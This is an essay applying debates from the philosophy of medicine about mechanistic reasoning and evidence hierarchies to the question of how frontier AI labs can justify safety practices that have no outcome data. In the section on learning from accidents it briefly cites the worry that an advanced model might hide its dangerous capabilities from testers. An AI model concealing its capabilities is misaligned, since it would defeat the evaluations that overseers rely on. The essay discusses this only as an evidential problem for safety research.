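# Mechanistic reasoning as evidence for untested safety practices

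## Why many safety practices have no outcome data

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety practice is any measure an organisation adopts to make harm less likely or less severe. Researchers, legislators and the labs' own employees have proposed dozens of safety practices for these companies. Most of the proposals include an explanation of how the practice would prevent harm, but very few include a measurement showing that it does. Mechanistic reasoning is inferring what a measure will achieve from knowledge of how it works. Philosophers of medicine have argued for decades about how far doctors may rely on it, and a lab faces the same question when someone urges it to adopt a plausible but untested practice.

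One proposed safety practice is for a lab to have an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to management. The explanation is easy to follow: auditors find lapses that managers missed or preferred not to mention, the board orders repairs, and fewer lapses lead to accidents. But finding out whether labs with such a team actually have fewer accidents would require outcome data, meaning observations of how often the harm occurs with and without the practice.

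Outcome data usually come from comparative studies, in which researchers compare people who received an intervention with people who did not. In a randomised trial, the strictest kind, researchers assign the intervention by lot, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start. When the outcome that matters is too rare or too slow to observe, researchers often measure a surrogate outcome instead, which is easier to measure and stands in for the real one, as blood pressure does for strokes. One surrogate in AI safety is the share of attempted attacks that get past a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a recurring international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, found that this share has been falling but remains relatively high. Researchers cannot work out from this share alone how many people were harmed.

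### How medicine ranks evidence

Evidence-based medicine (EBM) is the movement that ranks comparative studies, above all randomised trials, over mechanistic reasoning and expert opinion. Its founders described it as "the conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence". Few doctors would reject that aim, but EBM is distinctive in its view of which evidence is best. Fiorentino and Dammann summarise the usual hierarchy in *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*. Randomised trials, and systematic reviews that pool them, rank highest. Observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not, rank in the middle. Mechanistic reasoning, clinical experience and expert opinion rank lowest, and some versions of the hierarchy leave them out.

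The ranking follows from the ways a comparison can mislead. If patients who take a drug recover more often, the drug may have cured them, but Fiorentino and Dammann point out that the pattern could also come from chance, bias in the study, or a common cause such as better general health among those who took the drug. Random assignment deals with common causes, including ones nobody has thought of. Mechanistic reasoning ranks low for a different reason. EBM's founders held that knowledge of basic biology often misleads doctors when no clinical research has checked it. Philosophers of science have disputed the hierarchy, some because they think it undervalues evidence about mechanisms. The dispute matters for AI labs because the case for most of their safety practices consists of the two kinds of evidence that EBM ranks lowest.

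### Why nobody can run the trial

Suppose that every lab has a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic accident, and that some practice would cut the chance to 0.5%. (These rates are invented for the illustration. Nobody knows the real ones.) Researchers assign labs at random to two arms, one with the practice and one without, and count accidents. They want 80% power: if the practice really does halve the rate, the study should have an 80% chance of detecting it. They test at the 5% level: if the practice does nothing, they should wrongly announce an effect only one time in twenty. A standard formula gives the number of lab-years, one lab operating for one year, that each arm needs:

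n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly accident rates without and with the practice, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, the squared term is 7.84, the bracket is 0.014875 and the divisor is 0.000025. Each arm therefore needs about 4,700 lab-years.

Twelve companies have published a frontier safety policy. With six in each arm, the trial would have to run for roughly 780 years. After a more realistic ten years, the researchers could expect 0.9 accidents across both arms. There would be a 40% chance that no lab had an accident, in which case the researchers would have learned almost nothing about the practice.

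Trials would still need to be large under other assumptions. Detecting the effect of a practice that eliminated the 1% risk entirely would take nearly 800 lab-years per arm. Detecting a halving of a 0.1% rate, which is arguably closer to what people mean by catastrophe, would take about 47,000. More common harms require fewer lab-years, but detecting a halving of even a 20% yearly rate of lesser accidents would take about 200 per arm, or more than thirty years with twelve labs.

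Some safety practices could be tested in a trial within a single lab. A company could switch on a content filter for a random half of its users and compare the two halves within a week. However, it would be counting harmful answers and successful attacks, which are surrogate outcomes. Other practices, such as having a board risk committee, apply to the whole company, so there is no obvious way to randomize them within one.

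The small number of labs is only part of the difficulty in comparing them. Comparisons are also confounded, because a company that takes safety seriously will probably adopt more practices and also be more careful in ways that no policy document records. Its good record would then make every practice it had adopted look effective, whether or not it was. Labs also adopt practices in bundles. A published policy typically introduces tests, safeguards, security measures and oversight together, so if accidents then became rarer, nobody could tell which of them was responsible. Once every lab has adopted a practice, no lab without it is left for comparison.

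Labs also replace their models within months, and a result from one generation may not hold for the next. In a 2025 update on risk management, the *International AI Safety Report* stated that the effectiveness of current measures at preventing harm is often uncertain and varies across time and applications.

Much of the harm would also fall on people outside the lab, such as victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic who never dealt with the company. Someone has to trace that harm to a model before it can be counted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the prevalence of emerging risks among the evidence gaps, and describes limited information sharing between developers, cloud providers and hosting platforms, each of which sees part of what happens.

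Older industries partly made up for missing outcome data by learning from their accidents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI companies can count on doing the same, because some of the harms could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to apply the lesson, and because capabilities may advance before adequate safeguards exist. They add that an advanced model might conceal its dangerous capabilities from its testers, a problem aviation never had. This would make surrogate measurements less reliable, as well as outcome data.

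### The practices, and what experts thought of them

The practices most often proposed for frontier AI labs include:

- tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, before and after release
- red teaming (commissioned attempts to make a model misbehave) and audits by outside organisations
- training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests
- monitoring of deployed models and their users
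- security for model weights, the numerical parameters that amount to the model itself
- release in stages, starting with few users
- a commitment to pause development or release if safeguards fall short
- reporting of accidents and near misses
- a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team

In spring 2023, when few of these practices were customary, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts about them. The survey, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), went to 92 people from labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Respondents rated their agreement with up to 50 statements of the form "AGI labs should..." on a scale from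 −2 to 2.

Across the 50 statements, an average of 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed, and the mean score was 1.39. Risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, safety restrictions and red teaming each had 98% agreement. Even the least popular statement, that labs should notify one another before deploying powerful models, had a mean score of 0.4, which still indicates agreement. Lab employees agreed more strongly than academics, with mean scores of 1.54 and 1.16, though there were only 13 academics.

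The survey is weaker evidence about safety than these percentages make it look. Schuett and colleagues asked whether labs should adopt each practice, not how much harm it would prevent, and they acknowledge that they do not know why respondents agreed or disagreed. They drew many of the statements from what labs were already doing or planning, and they say that their selection of respondents probably favoured people they knew of. Two reviewers raised these points in the *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, a commissioned public review that was otherwise favourable. One remarked that the items captured agreement in principle without making respondents weigh the trade-offs that real governance involves. Schuett and colleagues had already acknowledged that the abstract wording probably raised agreement, but they considered this a strength because others could start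 from the broadly supported ideas and work out the details.

They also outlined how a practice becomes law. Companies experiment with different mechanisms, best practices emerge, these inform standards, and legislators write the standards into statute. None of these steps requires anyone to check whether accidents became rarer. A practice can become law based only on plausibility and professional agreement, and to a large extent this has happened since.

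### From opinion to published policy

A company first published a frontier safety policy in September 2023, a few months after the survey. Such a policy sets out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do when a test shows danger. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, originally proposed the idea. Twelve companies had such a policy by 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table shows how many of the twelve policies contain each element, according to METR's March and December 2025 editions.

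| Element of the policy | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger new measures | 9 | 9 |
| Schedule for evaluations | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |

These are counts of topics covered, but a policy can cover a topic thinly. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, although the 2023 survey had found clear support for both. These scores measure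 written commitments, which a company may exceed or fail to keep.

Respondents in 2023 gave a mean score of 1.6 to pausing development when a lab detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an advocacy organisation's periodic grading of AI companies. The index records no published framework for the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Anthropic's C+ was the highest overall grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades are averages of seven experts' judgments, so they too belong to the lowest tier of EBM's hierarchy.

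Published testing is just as uneven. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found model-specific safety-test results for 31 of them (The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). The companies may have run other tests in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

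Outside evaluation, one of the ideas with 98% support in 2023, has become common, but it is harder to find out what companies do with the results. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Companies may well have fixed some of the problems without announcing it. But an evaluation prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and for most of these findings there is no public record of anybody doing so.

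Legislators are now making the voluntary policies mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar schemes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Californian law as a way out of what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench measures that do not work and late rules may leave society exposed. The law is supposed to generate the missing evidence by making companies disclose the basis for their practices and report serious incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considered it too early to assess how such requirements affect actual risk. Incident reports would at least provide a count of harms, but most will come from companies under much the same obligations, so there will be few labs without the practices to use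 as a comparison.

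## What mechanistic reasoning is

A lab that cannot compare accident rates can still explain how a safety practice would work. The explanation's value as evidence depends on what it describes and what people infer from it. Philosophers have developed terms for both, mostly using examples from biology and medicine.

### What counts as a mechanism

Roughly, a mechanism is a set of parts that produce some effect through what they do and how they fit together. Philosophers of science began trying to define the term more exactly in the 1990s. Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition was arguably the first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). He defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws".

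In *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver objected to defining mechanisms in terms of laws, because biologists rarely have any. No law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, for example. They instead defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. In one of their examples, a nerve cell passes on a signal by releasing molecules, which drift across a narrow gap, attach to receptors on the next cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and attaching are the activities. In 2002, Glennan also dropped laws from his definition and referred instead to stable generalisations about how a change in one part changes another.

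After a decade of debate without an agreed definition of a mechanism, Illari and Williamson proposed one in *What is a Mechanism?* that they thought supporters of all the main rival definitions could accept. They defined a mechanism for a phenomenon as entities and activities organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Most philosophers in the field now use a similar definition. It drops the earlier requirement that changes be regular, because some mechanisms work only once or only occasionally.

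These definitions all include parts, something that the parts do, an arrangement, and an effect that the arrangement explains. None of them requires machinery in the everyday sense. Machamer and colleagues discussed only nerve cells and molecules, and left open whether their account also fitted social mechanisms. *An Introduction to Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018), a handbook chapter for medical researchers, includes social and technological mechanisms. By that standard, an internal audit team at a lab is part of a mechanism. The parts are auditors, managers and board members, who inspect, report and order repairs. The arrangement matters as much as the people do, because if the same auditors sent the same reports to management instead of the board, the board might never order a repair.

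Machamer and colleagues also explain how to find gaps in the description of a mechanism. In a mechanism written as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name that activity. A link is one such step in the chain from an intervention to an outcome, and researchers can support or test each link separately.

Mechanistic reasoning is different from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings. But interpretability findings could support a step in a mechanistic argument about a technical safeguard.

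### From a mechanism to a prediction

Mechanistic reasoning is an inference that somebody makes from mechanisms, which exist whether or not anybody knows about them. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, defines mechanistic reasoning as "an inferential chain (or web)" that links an intervention to a patient-relevant outcome through the relevant mechanisms. A patient-relevant outcome is one that makes people feel better or live longer. For a safety practice, the counterpart would be fewer people harmed.

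Howick illustrates the definition with hormone replacement therapy, which doctors once prescribed widely because they believed it protected women's hearts. A woman swallows oestrogen, her body absorbs it, and the oestrogen attaches to receptors on various cells. It then lowers the level of fats in her blood, widens her blood vessels and makes clots less likely. Clots and fatty deposits contribute to heart attacks, so she should be less likely to have one. But in 2002 a large randomised trial suggested that women on the therapy were more likely to die of heart disease. Some researchers have since argued that the therapy does protect women in their fifties, but others dispute this.

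Howick's main point is that even a true description of a mechanism is not yet evidence that an intervention helps. Oestrogen may do everything in the list above and still fail to prevent heart attacks. To predict whether an intervention will help, a doctor needs to know all the relevant mechanisms and how the intervention affects each one, which is a demanding standard. An intervention usually sets off more than one process, which is why Howick speaks of a web as well as a chain.

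Some of those processes may form an offsetting pathway, a second route by which the same intervention weakens, cancels or reverses its intended effect. *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* (Aronson, Auker‐Howlett and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the treatment of MERS, a severe respiratory disease. Mycophenolic acid stopped the MERS virus from multiplying in laboratory cultures, and some doctors gave it to patients. The reasoning about the virus was correct but incomplete, because the drug also suppresses the immune system, which a patient needs to fight the infection. Researchers later found that infected marmosets died more often when they received the drug.

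Finding an offsetting pathway does not always reveal a treatment's net effect. Aronson and colleagues also discuss certain blood-pressure drugs that increase the amount of ACE-2, a protein on the surface of cells. The virus that causes COVID-19 enters cells by attaching to ACE-2, so the drugs might make the disease worse. But ACE-2 also protects the lungs from injury, so the drugs might make it milder. Both pathways may well operate in the same patient, and knowing that they exist is not enough to tell which is stronger. In mid-2020, the available comparisons of patients were inconclusive too.

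Doctors meet such reversals fairly often. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the very condition for which doctors prescribe them.

### Evidence that a mechanism exists

Philosophers use "mechanistic evidence" to mean at least two things, which causes much of their disagreement. One is evidence that a mechanism exists, such as a blood test showing that oestrogen lowers blood fats. Another is evidence, inferred from the mechanism, that an intervention works, such as a reason to expect fewer deaths from heart disease. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that the first can be strong while the second is weak or missing. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* (Auker‐Howlett and Wilde, 2019) discusses her argument using the example of hormone replacement therapy. The therapy's effects on blood fats were well established, but nobody knew enough about the rest of the system to infer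 an effect on deaths.

The same ambiguity arose between Jon Williamson and Howick. Williamson and Federica Russo had argued that establishing a cause takes evidence of a mechanism as well as a correlation, and Howick had criticised them for it. Williamson replied in a letter that he and Howick were talking about different things. Williamson meant evidence that some suitable mechanism links cause and effect, which he thought even a randomised trial could supply, whereas Howick meant reasoning from known mechanisms to a prediction. Howick answered that evidence for a mechanism is useful only to the extent that it supports a claim about what the intervention does. He also doubted that a trial could provide such evidence without circularity, because it would require assuming that every effect has a mechanism behind it.

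In *Mechanistic evidence*, Illari (2011) asks whether "mechanistic" describes the type of evidence or what it is evidence of. She adds that people should say which mechanism they want evidence of and how much evidence they require. Marchionni and Reijula, in *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it for policy?*, also reject the idea that a particular research method makes evidence mechanistic. A laboratory experiment, an autopsy, a computer simulation or a clinical trial can each reveal part of a mechanism.

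The same ambiguity can arise at a lab. Suppose board minutes show that an audit team reports every quarter and the board orders repairs each time. The minutes are good evidence that the mechanism exists and operates, but they justify a prediction of fewer accidents only when combined with the claim that the lapses the auditors find are the ones that would have led to accidents. If auditors mostly find missing signatures, the mechanism could run perfectly for years without preventing any accidents.

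An explanation with no evidence for any of its links is weaker still. Auker-Howlett and Wilde argue that mechanistic reasoning starts from evidence of a mechanism, and that a psychologically compelling story does not qualify. Parkkinen and colleagues call such accounts "just-so stories". Many arguments for safety practices at AI labs begin this way and become mechanistic reasoning only once there is evidence for the links.

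Not everyone would act on mechanistic reasoning alone. In *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, the clinical pharmacologist Jeffrey Aronson (2016) accepts that mechanisms can suggest hypotheses, but calls it "a capital mistake" to base a treatment on a mechanism before showing that the predicted outcome occurs. Howick accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence when the knowledge behind it is good enough. This disagreement matters more to labs than to most doctors, because nobody can run the test Aronson asks for on many of the labs' practices.

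### Surrogates, analogies and opinions

For a surrogate outcome to stand in for the outcome that matters, a mechanism has to connect the two. Heart attack survivors were more likely to have irregular heartbeats and to die suddenly, so doctors once gave them drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The surrogate outcome was fewer irregular heartbeats. The drugs achieved this, but a trial found that the drugs increased deaths. Parkkinen and colleagues argue, with hindsight, that doctors had little reason to think steadier heartbeats would mean fewer deaths.

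Measurements of a surrogate are still useful. If a study shows that an intervention changes an intermediate step, Parkkinen and colleagues count it as evidence about the mechanism, because it supports one part of the route to the final outcome. A lab that switches on a filter and sees fewer successful attacks on its model has evidence that the filter stops some attacks. The lab needs separate evidence to link those attacks to people being hurt, such as evidence about what attackers do with the answers and whether they could have found them elsewhere.

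Analogies can also supply evidence about a mechanism if the two cases share it. Aronson and colleagues illustrate this with two animal experiments on MERS. Rhesus macaques with the disease showed signs of recovery after treatment with two antiviral drugs, interferon and ribavirin. But macaques get only a mild form of MERS, without the severe lung damage seen in human patients, so the experiment could not show whether the drugs prevent that damage. An experiment on marmosets is more informative because their disease is much closer to the human one. A similar check applies to the argument that AI labs should require two approvals for sensitive actions because banks require two signatures for large payments. The comparison gives the argument some support if both rules stop wrongdoing in the same way, but very little if bank employees can recognise a suspicious payment and lab employees cannot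 recognise a suspicious request.

Expert opinion is further removed from mechanistic reasoning. An expert who recommends red teaming may have a mechanism in mind and good evidence for it. But the 2023 survey of AI governance experts did not record which mechanism each respondent had in mind when rating practices. Other people can examine each step of an argument about a mechanism, which they cannot do with a rating.

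### Causing a harm and preventing it

People who know how a harm comes about often assume that they know how to prevent it, which Aronson and colleagues consider a major obstacle to effective public health programmes. In their central example, the evidence that cigarette smoke causes lung cancer is overwhelming, but it "tells you nothing about how to help someone stop smoking". Measures against smoking work through the price of cigarettes, advertising, availability, addiction and pressure from friends, rather than through what smoke does to the lungs. People who work on tobacco control have long understood this, but Aronson and colleagues think that most efforts against obesity and alcohol misuse still consist of explaining the risk or advising caution.

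The same confusion can affect safety practices from accident investigations. Investigators reconstruct how a harm happened and then recommend changes. A careful reconstruction deserves confidence, but the recommendations depend on a different mechanism, for which the investigators may have no evidence.

In an invented case, an engineer who is late for a deadline skips a safety test, the company releases the model, and a criminal uses it for a cyberattack. Investigators confirm every step from logs and messages, then recommend a checklist that engineers must sign before each release. The checklist would prevent the next attack only if hurried engineers ran the test instead of just signing, the test revealed the danger, and someone delayed the release because of it. The investigators could run the skipped test to find out whether it would have revealed the danger, but they can't learn from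 the logs how engineers will treat the checklist six months after it is introduced.

The checklist also has to work nearly every time the danger arises, with different engineers and deadlines, whereas the accident had to happen only once. Investigators normally study the case that went wrong. If engineers had skipped the same test before twenty harmless releases, enforcing it would prevent less harm per release than the one bad case suggests.

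Investigations are still useful. Knowing the cause shows where a practice might intervene, and a practice that addresses none of the known causes is unlikely to work. But the claim that a practice will succeed at that point needs separate evidence.

### An invented example: two people to approve a copy

Suppose a lab requires two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights. The rule is meant to prevent theft by a dishonest employee, or by an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. The lab, the rule's details and all the numbers below are invented. The causal chain from the rule to less harm has at least six links.

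| Link | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| The storage system blocks any copy without two approvals | Every way of copying the weights goes through this system, including backups and administrators' accounts |
| A thief with one account needs a second employee's approval | The thief has no accomplice and does not control a second account |
| The second employee examines the request and sees that something is wrong | Malicious requests look different from routine ones, and the employee has the time and knowledge to notice |
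| The second employee refuses, which stops the copy | No manager overrules the refusal, and the thief cannot keep asking until somebody agrees |
| The thief does not get the weights in another way | The other ways are harder or riskier |
| Fewer people come to harm | Somebody would have used the stolen weights for harm that they could not otherwise have done |

A short argument for the rule is that no single person can steal the weights if two must approve. This leaves out the step in which the second employee examines the request, an omission Machamer and colleagues would call a missing arrow. That step is also probably the one most likely to fail, because an employee who approves fifty legitimate requests a week may soon stop reading them.

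The lab could test several links in days or weeks, whereas a trial across labs would take centuries. Its security team could try to copy the weights with only one approval, to look for routes that bypass the system. It could also mix fake malicious requests with real ones and count how many of the fake ones employees refuse. These tests would not show whether stolen weights lead to harm, which depends on people outside the company.

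The rule may also have an offsetting pathway. Employees who find the approvals slow may stop deleting copies they might need again. This leaves more copies on more machines, and each copy is another target for an outside intruder who bypasses the approval process.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that theft through a single employee's account makes up half of the total risk of theft, and break-ins from outside make up the other half. The storage system covers 80% of the ways to copy the weights, and the second employee catches half of the malicious requests. Theft through a single account then falls by 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, which lowers the total risk by 20%. But if the leftover copies raise the risk of a break-in by 40%, the total, as a multiple of the original risk, is

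0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1

and the rule has achieved nothing. Someone who followed only the links in the table would have predicted a 20% reduction, and could have had good evidence for every one of them. The lab could check for this particular problem by counting the copies of its weights before it introduces the rule and again a few months later.

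## Whether a causal claim needs both a mechanism and a statistical comparison

Supporters of evidence-based medicine (EBM) think that a good enough comparison of patients can establish that a treatment works, even if nobody knows how it works. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that researchers need evidence of a mechanism as well. Supporters of this view, called the Russo-Williamson thesis, have since developed it into a general view of causal research, Evidential Pluralism, and a programme for reforming medicine, EBM+. If the thesis is right, evidence of a mechanism is not enough by itself either, so a lab that can explain a safety practice in detail but has no outcome data has not established that the practice works.

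### The argument for the thesis

The usual wording comes from *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013). To establish that A causes B in medicine, "one normally needs to establish two things": that A and B are correlated, after allowing for B's other known causes, and that some mechanism links A to B and can account for the difference A makes.

Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, defines these terms more exactly. Let C stand for the potential confounders, which are factors correlated with both A and B. A and B are suitably correlated if A still makes a difference to the probability of B among people who are alike in C:

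P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | C)

Researchers have "established" a claim, in Williamson's sense, when they may use it as evidence for further claims. They need to be confident that the claim is true and that later research will not overturn it, but they can still be wrong. His example is the claim that stress is the main cause of stomach ulcers, which researchers could once have called established and later found to be false.

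The argument begins with the many ways A and B can be correlated without A causing B. The table applies some of the explanations on Williamson's list to an invented finding that labs with an internal audit team report fewer accidents.

| Explanation | How it could produce the finding |
|---|---|
| Causation | Auditors find lapses, and managers repair them before they lead to accidents |
| Reverse causation | Labs that have few accidents can spare staff for auditing |
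| Confounding | Cautious executives set up audit teams and also release fewer risky models |
| Detection bias | Labs with auditors classify mishaps differently and so report fewer accidents |
| Chance | There are few labs, and the ones with auditors were lucky |
| Fishing | The researcher compared dozens of practices with dozens of kinds of accident and reported the one match |
| Temporal trends | Audit teams became common while models were becoming safer for other reasons |
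| Overlapping meanings | A mishap counts as an accident only if no auditor has dealt with it |

More data will rule out some of these explanations but not others. Clarke and colleagues give the example of bread prices in Britain and the sea level in Venice, which are correlated because both have been rising. No amount of extra data would remove that correlation. People dismiss it because they know enough about bread and the sea to see that nothing connects them.

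The next premise is that a real cause acts through some mechanism. Only the first row of the table involves a mechanism by which auditing reduces accidents. Evidence of such a mechanism would therefore help to distinguish causation from the other explanations in the table, and Russo and Williamson conclude that researchers need it in addition to the correlation. Researchers also need the correlation, because an offsetting pathway may cancel the mechanism's effect.

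The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which classifies substances and other exposures by whether they cause cancer, reasoned this way about mobile phones. The largest study found a correlation between the heaviest phone use and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study confirmed it. But the evidence of a mechanism was weak. According to Williamson, the agency considered chance or bias the most likely explanation for the correlation, though it did not rule out that phones cause cancer.

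In *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis* (2022), Michael Wilde, who has himself worked on EBM+, accepts that a correlation is not enough to establish a cause, but notes that this does not show that one must also establish a mechanism. Randomisation, for example, can rule out confounding without showing how the treatment works. Russo and Williamson also argue that people use causal claims to explain things as well as to predict them, and that an explanation has to point to a mechanism. This will not persuade someone who thinks that "he smoked for forty years" already explains a case of lung cancer.

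### What researchers must establish, and which studies they can use

*Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) divides Evidential Pluralism into two parts. Under object pluralism, researchers must establish both a correlation and a mechanism. Under study pluralism, they should examine both comparative studies and mechanistic studies, which test for particular features of a mechanism. Separating the two parts avoids misreading the thesis as simply a demand for two kinds of study.

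A single study can contribute evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, the two things object pluralism requires. Williamson, who told Howick that even a trial can be evidence of a mechanism, lists the conditions under which trials alone establish that one exists, whatever its details. There must be enough independent, good-quality trials, their results must agree, and the effect must be large. Researchers must also have ruled out data fishing, temporal trends and variables with overlapping meanings, and nothing else they know can count against a mechanism. The only remaining explanations are then causation and reverse causation, and the order of events usually decides between them. Williamson adds that these conditions rarely hold in practice. Among IARC's many evaluations, he suggests only one possible example, the finding that mists of strong acids cause cancer.

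Mechanistic studies can likewise make up for weak comparisons. In 2002, IARC had evidence that Chinese herbs containing aristolochic acid cause cancer, but only limited evidence from humans about the acid itself. When it reviewed the acid again some years later, it had little new evidence from comparisons of people but much more about how the acid acts in the body, and it classified the acid as a cause of cancer because of that mechanistic evidence.

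Williamson allows trials to count as evidence of a mechanism, which protects object pluralism from most counterexamples but also makes it less demanding. Researchers who have eliminated every other explanation of a correlation have already shown that A causes B, and they can infer that a mechanism exists without doing more research. Study pluralism has more practical consequences. Most trials fall short of Williamson's conditions, and in those cases he and EBM's supporters would disagree about whether to look at the laboratory evidence.

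### The disputed cases

Both sides appeal to the history of medicine. Clarke and colleagues describe two discoveries that scientists accepted only once they had both kinds of evidence. In one case, cholera struck Hamburg in 1892 but largely spared neighbouring Altona, even though Altona lay downstream of Hamburg's sewage. Unlike Hamburg, Altona filtered its water through sand. Some scientists still doubted that the filters made the difference until Robert Koch counted bacteria before and after filtration and found that the sand removed them.

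With anthrax, the evidence came in the opposite order, mechanism first. Koch and Louis Pasteur had worked out much of how a bacillus causes the disease, but full acceptance came only in 1881, after Pasteur tested a vaccine. His team randomly divided 50 sheep into two groups, vaccinated one, and then injected all 50 with anthrax. All 25 unvaccinated sheep died of the disease, and none of the vaccinated ones did.

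These histories show what persuaded scientists, but scientists may demand too much evidence. Howick's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna who found in the 1840s that fewer women died of childbed fever when doctors disinfected their hands. His colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it. Russo and Williamson cite the case in support of their thesis. Howick replies that many mothers and babies would have survived if hospitals had acted on the comparison alone. He adds that Donald Gillies, the historian and philosopher whose account Russo and Williamson used, had drawn the same lesson. Alex Broadbent also argues, in *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), that Semmelweis's claim was established before anybody discovered the mechanism.

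Pluralists can answer that establishing a claim is different from acting on it. Williamson accepts that doctors may adopt a measure as a precaution when it has few drawbacks or when doing nothing could cause serious harm, and handwashing has few drawbacks. This answer is fair, but it makes the thesis matter less, because if hospitals should have adopted handwashing anyway, their decision did not depend on whether Semmelweis had established that it worked.

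Barry Marshall and Robin Warren met similar disbelief when they proposed that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes peptic ulcers. Russo and Williamson again note that acceptance came with the mechanism, and Howick again sees a warning about delay. The precautionary answer can be given here too, though treating patients with antibiotics costs more than washing hands. The case also shows that beliefs about mechanisms can keep people from accepting a true claim. Many doctors thought that bacteria could not survive in stomach acid, which seemed a good reason to ignore the evidence.

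Smoking has been the hardest case for pluralists. Howick argues that many countries would have gained years of life expectancy decades earlier if governments had restricted smoking before scientists knew how it causes lung cancer. Wilde describes two possible replies. A pluralist can deny that anybody had established the causal claim at that stage, since some gene might have disposed people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Or a pluralist can say that the comparisons of smokers and non-smokers had already established that some mechanism existed.

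Wilde rejects both responses. Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered the common-cause explanation in a 1962 report, decided that smoking was the better explanation, and suggested educational campaigns and restrictions on smoking in public places. Wilde thinks these measures would have seemed out of place if the claim had not been established, because a mistake would have wasted money and public trust. He also doubts that the comparisons could establish a mechanism when they revealed so little about its details. This second point is weaker, because Williamson asks only for evidence that a mechanism exists. The first is also open to dispute, since governments sometimes take costly precautions. Wilde admits his argument is not conclusive.

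Gillies, Clarke and others had listed smoking among the cases that support the thesis, but Gillies later changed his mind. By 2019 he had concluded that scientists were justified in 1976 in treating smoking as an established cause of lung cancer, although the mechanism was only plausible at the time. He therefore proposed a weaker thesis, that researchers must establish the correlation but need only a plausible mechanism. For a mechanism to be plausible in his sense, general background knowledge has to support it. In 1976 scientists knew that cigarette smoke contains many chemicals, that some of these were likely to reach the lungs, and that certain chemicals cause tumours.

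Wilde tries to keep both the stronger thesis and Gillies's weaker version by separating what is needed to establish a cause from what can be inferred afterward. A fire inspector can establish that a house burned down before she knows what started the fire, and then conclude that something started it. In the same way, scientists could establish that smoking causes cancer while its mechanism was merely plausible, and then infer that a mechanism exists. This is consistent, but it leaves researchers with only Gillies's weaker version as a guide to what evidence to collect.

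Howick also lists treatments that doctors accepted without knowing how they worked. People took aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and scientists still do not fully understand how general anaesthesia works. Williamson doubts that comparative studies alone established either treatment, because both were in use long before systematic trials. The examples also do not refute a thesis that requires only that a mechanism exist. A surgeon who has watched hundreds of patients lose consciousness after inhaling a gas, and wake after it is withdrawn, has little reason to doubt that the gas affects the body, even without knowing how.

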